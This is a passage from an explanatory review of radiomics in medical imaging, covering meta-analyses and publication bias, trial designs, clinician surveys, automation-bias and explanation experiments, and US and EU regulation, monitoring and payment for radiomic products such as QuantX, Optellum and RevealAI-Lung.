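In *An overview of meta-analyses on radiomics*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2023) recalculated 53 meta-analyses, each of which pooled the results of several studies of the same question. Together they covered 497 studies and 65,955 people. The team rated each meta-analysis by the strength of the association, the number of participants, how much the studies disagreed, and signs of bias. They rated three as convincing and seven as highly suggestive. The other 43 were rated weak, mostly because they had too few participants.

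The pooled measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. A value of 1 means the test is useless. The table shows the three convincing results. Its third column converts each odds ratio into the accuracy of a test that performs equally well in people with and without the condition.

| Task | Diagnostic odds ratio | Correct in each group | Confidence in the original review's methods |
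|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation in low-grade brain tumours, from MRI | 7.2 | 73% | Critically low |
| COVID-19 or another viral pneumonia, from CT | 26.7 | 84% | Critically low |
| High-grade brain tumour or metastasis, from MRI | 48.8 | 87% | Low |

"Convincing" here means that the association is very unlikely to be zero, not that the test is accurate enough to use. A test that is wrong for 27% of patients could hardly replace a tissue sample for detecting IDH mutations. A swab can also distinguish COVID-19 from other infections.

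All ten of the convincing and highly suggestive results concern the current state of the tissue, such as whether a kidney tumour is benign or whether a liver cancer has invaded small vessels. None concerns survival, recurrence or response to treatment, which most handcrafted signatures are meant to predict. These outcomes may be harder to predict, or it may just take longer to collect enough patients with known outcomes. The search ended in November 2022, so stronger evidence could have appeared since.

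Pooling reduces random error but can't remove errors that many studies share. If most of the original teams selected features using their test patients, the pooled figure will be precise but too high. Zhong and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in the methods of the 44 reviews they examined, rating their confidence as low for 5 and critically low for the other 39.

### The missing negative results

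All 53 meta-analyses found a statistically significant association, which is suspicious. The sample of 149 papers is also suspicious, because only one reported a negative result. Even if all 149 models worked and each study had a 90% chance of showing that, we would expect about 15 negative results. Pozzi and colleagues cite a similar pattern in research on distinguishing recurrent brain tumours from radiation damage, where 26 of 27 studies were positive.

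Researchers can look for unpublished studies by comparing small studies with large ones. Small studies vary more by chance, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If the disappointing ones were not published, the scatter will be lopsided, with small studies reporting better results than large ones. Pozzi and colleagues report that Egger's test, which measures this asymmetry, detected it (P = 0.017) in a meta-analysis of radiomics for cardiovascular risk with a pooled AUC of 0.81.

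Lopsidedness can also arise because small studies are more prone to overfitting, which would inflate their results even if every study were published. Tests for lopsidedness are also weak when there are few studies, and the cardiovascular analysis had only nine. Egger's test found no sign of lopsidedness in 28 of the 53 recalculated meta-analyses, and 35 had no excess of significant results. There is therefore good evidence of publication bias in the field as a whole, but it is hard to demonstrate for any single question.

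The bias probably affects external tests too. A team whose model fails at a second hospital may drop the project, or add the second hospital's patients to the training data and start again. Published studies would then underestimate how much accuracy a typical model loses at a new hospital.

### Trials in which a model guides care

Almost all the results so far come from old scans of patients whose outcomes were known. In a prospective test, the locked model scores new patients as they arrive. At first it can run silently, without doctors seeing the scores. This reveals practical failures that don't show up in old data, such as scans that the software can't process. It doesn't show whether seeing the score would help, because doctors might ignore it or make the same decision without it.

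To test whether a model helps patients, researchers need to assign patients at random to care with or without the model's result, then compare what happens to them. *Radiomics*, a review from May 2026, says such trials should show better survival, quality of life or cost-effectiveness, but are currently rare. Horvat and colleagues reported in May 2024 that no published study had used a model prospectively to support decisions, though some trials may have started since.

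Randomised trials of AI in cancer care are feasible in general. A review cited by Pozzi and colleagues assessed 57 published reports of such trials, covering AI of all kinds.

*Quantitative Imaging Advances in HPV-Positive Oropharyngeal Carcinoma* describes a 2023 study by Kann and colleagues that tested a deep-learning model on CT scans from a randomised trial of throat cancer treatment. The model is designed to detect cancer that has broken out of a lymph node. Trial scans make good test data because they come with carefully recorded outcomes. But the trial did not randomise use of the model, which played no part in anyone's treatment, so the study couldn't show whether using it would have helped.

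A trial also needs a decision that the score can change. *Radiomics-driven multimodal integration in precision radiotherapy for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (2026) organises its evidence around such decisions, including which treatment to choose and which tissue to irradiate. If the score rarely changes the decision, the trial has to be very large. Suppose 30% of patients have a recurrence under usual care, and the score changes treatment for one patient in ten, cutting those patients' risk from 40% to 20%. Overall recurrence would fall only from 30% to 28%, and a trial would need about 16,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

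A more efficient design calculates the score for every patient but randomises only those whose score indicates a different treatment from usual care. Half of them get the treatment indicated by the score and half get the usual one. The difference between the two groups is then 20 percentage points, so about 160 patients are enough, although the team would have to scan and score about 1,600 to find them. A group of hospitals could do this if they could all run the same locked model.

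## What clinicians and regulators need before a model is used

A model that predicts well at many hospitals will still go unused if doctors have no reason to consult it. In most countries a company also can't sell it for patient care until a regulator or an approved assessor has accepted the evidence.

### What clinicians ask for

No survey or interview study of what doctors need from radiomics models in particular seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest is a 2019 survey on AI in cancer imaging, which Koh presented in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting*. More than 66% of the 664 radiologists who responded thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Radiologists who like AI may be more willing to answer an online survey about it, so the true share could be lower.

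Surveys about imaging AI in general give more detail on the obstacles. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) found that about six in ten respondents saw ethical and legal issues as a hurdle, and more than half saw a lack of knowledge as one. In another survey of over 1,000 radiologists, cited in *Application of Machine Learning Methods to Improve the Performance of Ultrasound*, 77% favoured AI. Their main worries were cost, damage to their professional reputation and the extra work of maintaining the systems. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* covers a study in which Strohm and colleagues interviewed staff at Dutch hospitals. The main barriers included inconsistent technical performance and doubts about whether AI adds anything to patient care.

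Papers on radiomics mostly give their authors' opinions about what clinicians need. *Radiomics for radiation oncologists* attributes doctors' reluctance to a feeling that the models are a "black box", and recommends well-conducted trials to overcome it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the current challenges in the clinical application of AI-based Radiomics*, also blame rigid workflows, a lack of training and uncertainty about who is liable when a wrong prediction harms a patient. These opinions are plausible, but nobody seems to have checked them by surveying a large group of oncologists.

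Taken together with the failures in earlier sections, this evidence suggests what the doctors of the man with the lung tumour would need before acting on his score of 0.7:

- evidence that the model is accurate in patients like him, scanned on similar machines
- a stated use, such as deciding whether to offer chemotherapy after surgery
- a list of situations in which the model is known to fail
- a range around the score, since a model built from a different sample of patients might have given him 0.4
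- a warning if his scan is unsuitable
- a result that appears in the software they already use, without much extra work
- a clear answer about who is responsible if the prediction is wrong

The surveys directly support the claim that doctors want little extra work and clear responsibility. They give little evidence of how much doctors want score ranges or warnings about scans, because the questions were mainly about attitudes and broad obstacles.

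### What radiologists do when the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, measured it in nine radiologists looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain MRI scans. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms and once without. The software had wrongly marked at least one normal vessel in ten of the scans. The radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study, and the researchers first showed them five correct examples to build their trust.

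The table shows how three groups of three readers judged the vessels that the software had wrongly marked. Each group made 30 judgements with the software and 30 without.

| Experience | Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Same, with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without AI | Same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Most | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

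The software also helped the least experienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. This suggests the software had marked every aneurysm in the set, so the study couldn't test whether readers overlook aneurysms that the software misses. Many readers weren't worried about such misses because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the product for high sensitivity.

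The readers thought it was their job to sort out the software's false alarms, but the least experienced group recommended an MRI for 21 of the 30. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Some of what looks like misplaced trust may therefore be legal caution. Clearer rules on responsibility might reduce that caution, but a better explanation from the software would not.

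Half of the scans in the experiment contained a false alarm, which is a higher proportion than most hospitals would see. But false alarms can still outnumber real findings when a disease is rare. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm, or 20 in every 1,000. If software detects 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10% of people without one, it will flag 19 of those 20 people and 98 of the other 980, so 84% of its warnings will be false.

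Such software can save time for some readers and slow others down. In the study by Kim and colleagues, it cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. In an earlier study of the same product, *Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time*, a neuroradiologist became slightly faster, but another radiologist slowed down from 55 to 64 seconds per scan. A radiomics model would usually add more work than this software, because somebody has to outline the tumour or check the software's outline.

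### Whether explanations improve decisions

Xu and colleagues argue that doctors hesitate to rely on a prediction when they can't see what drives it, and that explanations would build trust. Experiments with other kinds of medical AI suggest that explanations do little to help doctors notice when a model is wrong.

The best-known study is a randomised experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems, including chest X-rays, and asked them to identify the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when each prediction came with a heat map.

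Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps could have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most clinicians apparently didn't recognise the problem.

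The type of explanation an AI gives can affect how persuasive its correct advice is. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues asked 220 doctors, most of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the suspicious area highlighted on the patient's X-ray, while others saw images of similar earlier cases. When the advice was correct, the doctors were right 93% of the time with highlighting and 85% with similar cases. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 24% and 26%, so neither type of explanation protected the doctors from bad advice.

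These results show why trust is a poor measure of success. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 of 100 patients. Doctor A always follows it and gets 80 right. Doctor B follows it for 76 of the 80 patients it classifies correctly and overrules it for 12 of the 20 it classifies incorrectly, so she gets 88 right. Doctor A would report more trust in the model, but doctor B's reliance is better justified. To measure justified reliance, researchers have to report separately how often doctors follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

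No comparable experiment on radiomic forecasts seems to exist. Doctors can't check a forecast of recurrence against the scan as they can a suspected aneurysm, so they might find the forecast harder to overrule. They might also be more inclined to ignore it.

One possible safeguard is to require doctors to commit to their own judgement before they see the model's output. AuntMinnie's *AI aids CT lung screening by assessing suspicious lung nodules* describes a study in which readers estimated the risk of cancer before seeing the software's score. In the aneurysm study, readers had to look at the AI's marks first, which may have strengthened the bias. A direct comparison of the two orders would show how much the order matters.

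### What US clearance requires

In the United States, a company has to state what its software does, for which patients and for which users. The FDA judges the evidence against this statement of intended use. Most software goes through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists, the company can ask for a new category through the De Novo procedure.

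QuantX, the breast MRI software, took the De Novo route in July 2017. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, explains that QuantX calculates its score from radiomic features. QuantX later served as the predicate for Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic, which assesses lung nodules (small spots) on CT. Optellum's product was then the predicate for another nodule program, RevealAI-Lung. Equivalence is thus a loose requirement, since it links breast MRI to lung CT and a neural network to a different type of algorithm.

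An FDA rule sets specific evidence requirements for software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancer. Innolitics' *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform* reproduces the rule, and the table compares it with what doctors might want.

| What doctors might want | In the US rule? |
|---|---|
| Description of the intended patients and users | Yes |
| Evidence that doctors judge lesions better with the software | Yes |
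| Test results for important subgroups and types of scanner | Yes |
| List of compatible scanners and scan protocols | Yes |
| Warnings about situations where the software may fail | Yes |
| A range of uncertainty for each patient's score | Not mentioned |
| An explanation of each patient's score | Not mentioned |
| Automatic rejection of unsuitable scans | Not mentioned |
| Evidence that patients live longer or better | Not mentioned |

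Companies usually meet the requirement about doctors' judgements with a reader study, in which doctors assess old scans with and without the software. This is stronger evidence than an AUC for the software alone because it includes how doctors respond to the score. But it doesn't show how the software affects patients, which would require a randomised trial.

### Radiomic products on the US market

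The table shows AUCs from the FDA submissions for three products that calculate a cancer score from image features.

| Product | Features | Software alone | Doctors without it | Doctors with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX (breast MRI) | Radiomic | 0.75 | – | – |
| Optellum (lung CT) | Learned by a neural network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| RevealAI-Lung (lung CT) | Thousands of computed features | Above 0.8, in other patients | 0.54 | 0.72 |

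QuantX shows two familiar problems, a drop in performance on test cases and sensitivity to how the outlines are drawn. According to Innolitics, its AUC was 0.86 on the cases used to build it and 0.75 on 111 test cases with automatic outlines. The AUC was 0.71 when the outlines varied as they did between the doctors in the reader study.

RevealAI-Lung, which the FDA cleared in January 2026, may be the closest of the recent products to conventional radiomics. The clearance documents (FDA, 2026) describe its features, some of which come from filtered versions of the image, as radiomic, but don't specify whether fixed formulas define all of them. The radiologist clicks on the centre of a nodule instead of outlining it, and the software gives a score from 0 to 1, which the documents describe as a relative risk, not a percentage. As is usual, the manufacturer wrote the evidence summary that the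 FDA published.

For the reader study, ten radiologists assessed 108 nodules, half of them malignant. The researchers matched the malignant and benign nodules for size (averages of 9.2 and 9.1 mm), so the software could not have helped merely by measuring size, the weakness Welch and colleagues found in a well-known signature. Matching also made the task unusually hard, and without the software the radiologists did little better than guessing. In practice they could use a nodule's size and the patient's history, so the software would probably help less.

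The radiologists' accuracy also varied less with the software. Their individual AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 without it and from 0.68 to 0.77 with it, which suggests that they relied heavily on the score. The summary has no separate results for nodules that the software misjudged, so readers can't tell how much of that reliance was justified. When the radiologists treated an estimated risk of 5% as the threshold for suspicion, the software raised the share of cancers they caught from 68% to 82%, but they still classified more than half of the benign nodules as suspicious.

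The external evidence is better than for most published radiomics models. The AUC was above 0.8 in all three groups, which came from the United States, Canada and the UK and included 675 patients in total. But 276 of those patients (41%) had cancer, a much higher share than among all people with small nodules.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker than the label suggests. The manufacturer trained the model on participants in a lung-cancer screening trial who were 55 to 74 years old, but the FDA cleared it for adults of any age whose nodules were found by chance, not for screening. According to the summary, the results did not depend on the patient's age or the scanner's manufacturer, but 108 nodules are too few to establish this for each subgroup. The label also permits scans with slices up to 5 mm apart, but the summary lists no subgroup analysis by slice thickness, which can change radiomic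 features more than most other settings.

Optellum's reader study was larger, with 12 doctors assessing 300 nodules, half of them malignant. The software scores each nodule from 1 to 10, and an accompanying chart gives the percentage of nodules with each score that were malignant. In the example in the Innolitics copy, a score of 10 corresponds to 93%. But the chart assumes that 30% of all nodules are malignant. At a hospital where only 5% are malignant, the same score would mean a risk of about 62%, even if the software separated malignant from benign nodules equally well.

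None of these products could help the man with the lung tumour, because his doctors already know that he has cancer and want a forecast. The closest cleared forecasting product predicts breast cancer from a screening mammogram. According to Innolitics, the program had an AUC of 0.70 for cancer within five years in its main study, which covered 77,511 exams from 44,112 patients. The manufacturer also had to show acceptable calibration. The main study is hundreds of times larger than most radiomics studies of recurrence, many of which report higher AUCs.

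Clearance also doesn't settle how to regulate models that hospitals build for themselves, as most radiomics teams do. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI that academic hospitals develop and use. He argues that such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

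### What European law requires

In the European Union, a manufacturer of diagnostic software usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The notified body checks the clinical evidence and the company's quality controls under the Medical Device Regulation. RevealAI-Lung obtained its European certificate in November 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *RevealAI-Lung software secures 510(k) clearance*. Outsiders have less to examine than in the United States, because the regulation requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class.

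A hospital may, under certain conditions, use software it built itself without going to a notified body, but it can't transfer that software to another institution. This makes it hard for other hospitals to use its radiomics models unless a company adopts them. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strict rules in principle but calls certification too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and devices made in-house.

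The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, which covers most software that would predict recurrence or recommend treatment. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, document their training data and design the software so that people can supervise it. The Act also requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias. The aneurysm study suggests that awareness may not be enough, since its readers described the danger of complacency themselves.

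These duties don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set this date and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards aren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

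Manufacturers got a delay, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) explains that they had wanted to meet all the AI requirements through device law alone. The negotiations produced an exemption for industrial AI but not for medical devices.

That may still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Medical Device Regulation and changing the list of laws that determines which products fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned in September 2026 that the reform could remove medical devices from those rules. Both testing companies and manufacturers have a commercial interest in how much testing is required. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre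 la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). A company that starts developing a radiomics product now therefore can't be sure which rules will apply when the product is ready to sell.

### Updates by the manufacturer

A locked model gives consistent results, but its manufacturer may want to retrain it or fix an error. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new clearance. A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by asking the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass and the possible risks. 510k Database, a website that copies FDA records, shows no such plan for RevealAI-Lung, so its manufacturer would probably need a new clearance to retrain it.

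Such a plan could suit radiomics well. For example, a manufacturer could get advance approval to add harmonisation corrections for new scanners, provided each correction passed a fixed test. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so it would not cover a hospital replacing its scanner, which changes the inputs to the software.

### Monitoring at the hospital

A model's performance can decline gradually as scans, patients or treatments change, which researchers call drift, or suddenly after a scanner upgrade. Monitoring the model's scores is the quickest way to notice a decline, because they are available long before patients' outcomes.

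Suppose the lung cancer model normally places 30% of patients in the high-risk group, and an upgrade that sharpens the images raises this to 45%. The hospital compares the recent share with 30% and investigates if the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If it scores 100 patients a month, it has nearly a 90% chance of detecting the change within the first month. If it scores ten a month, it needs about eight months of data for an 80% chance.

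If an unusual share of scores is high after a scanner upgrade, the upgrade may be responsible, or the hospital may have begun to receive sicker patients. Rerunning the model on its stored reference scans would detect only changes in the software. Scanning a phantom before and after the upgrade would be more useful, although some features behave differently in phantoms than in patients. The hospital could also stop using the scores after a major upgrade until it has checked them.

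Only patient outcomes can show whether the predictions are still accurate, and they can take years to become known. Even for lung nodules, the RevealAI-Lung studies required a tissue diagnosis or two years of scans to confirm that a nodule was benign. Checking forecasts of recurrence takes at least as long.

Doctors' responses to a model's predictions can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 70% risk of recurrence, and their doctors respond with chemotherapy that lowers the risk to 50%. About 50 patients then have a recurrence instead of 70, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. If the hospital lowered future predictions to match, doctors might stop offering chemotherapy to patients it would help. The hospital therefore has to record how the score affected each patient's treatment and account for this when evaluating the model.

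### Who checks and who pays

US manufacturers must report serious harm linked to their devices and correct defects, duties the FDA restated in its clearance letter for RevealDx's RevealAI-Lung. This system is better at catching broken machines than wrong predictions. If a patient with a 70% predicted risk stays well, nobody can tell from that one case whether the model was wrong or the patient was lucky, so few such errors will be reported. In Europe, the AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the manufacturer's instructions once its rules for medical devices apply.

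The hospital and the manufacturer each have part of the information needed for monitoring. The hospital knows when it changed a scanner and what happened to its patients, while the manufacturer knows how the model works and can compare many hospitals. It would be sensible for hospitals to scan phantoms and report scores and outcomes, and for the manufacturer to analyse the combined data. Some hospitals also buy AI through a platform that runs many companies' products. Optellum's score became available on RapidAI's platform, which advertises tools for AI governance, in October 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic Now Available on RapidAI's Enterprise Platform* (2026). A platform could make monitoring easier, but it adds another company that might be responsible for a mistake.

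Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, already pays hospitals $650 for an outpatient analysis with RevealAI-Lung, according to a company statement reported by AuntMinnie. When Optellum's score first became eligible, Medicare paid $600 to $700, according to AuntMinnie's *Optellum touts new Medicare reimbursement eligibility*. That payment used a temporary billing code, so the income is less secure than for an established procedure.

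A hospital paid for each analysis earns the same fee whether or not the score changes a decision or remains accurate. It must fund phantom scans, data collection and staff time from the same budget, so a hospital that checks its model carefully earns less from it than one that doesn't. An insurer could reduce this problem by paying only hospitals that show recent monitoring results. Payment may be harder to obtain for forecasts such as the lung cancer model's, because an insurer could reasonably ask what the score adds to the patient's age and cancer stage.
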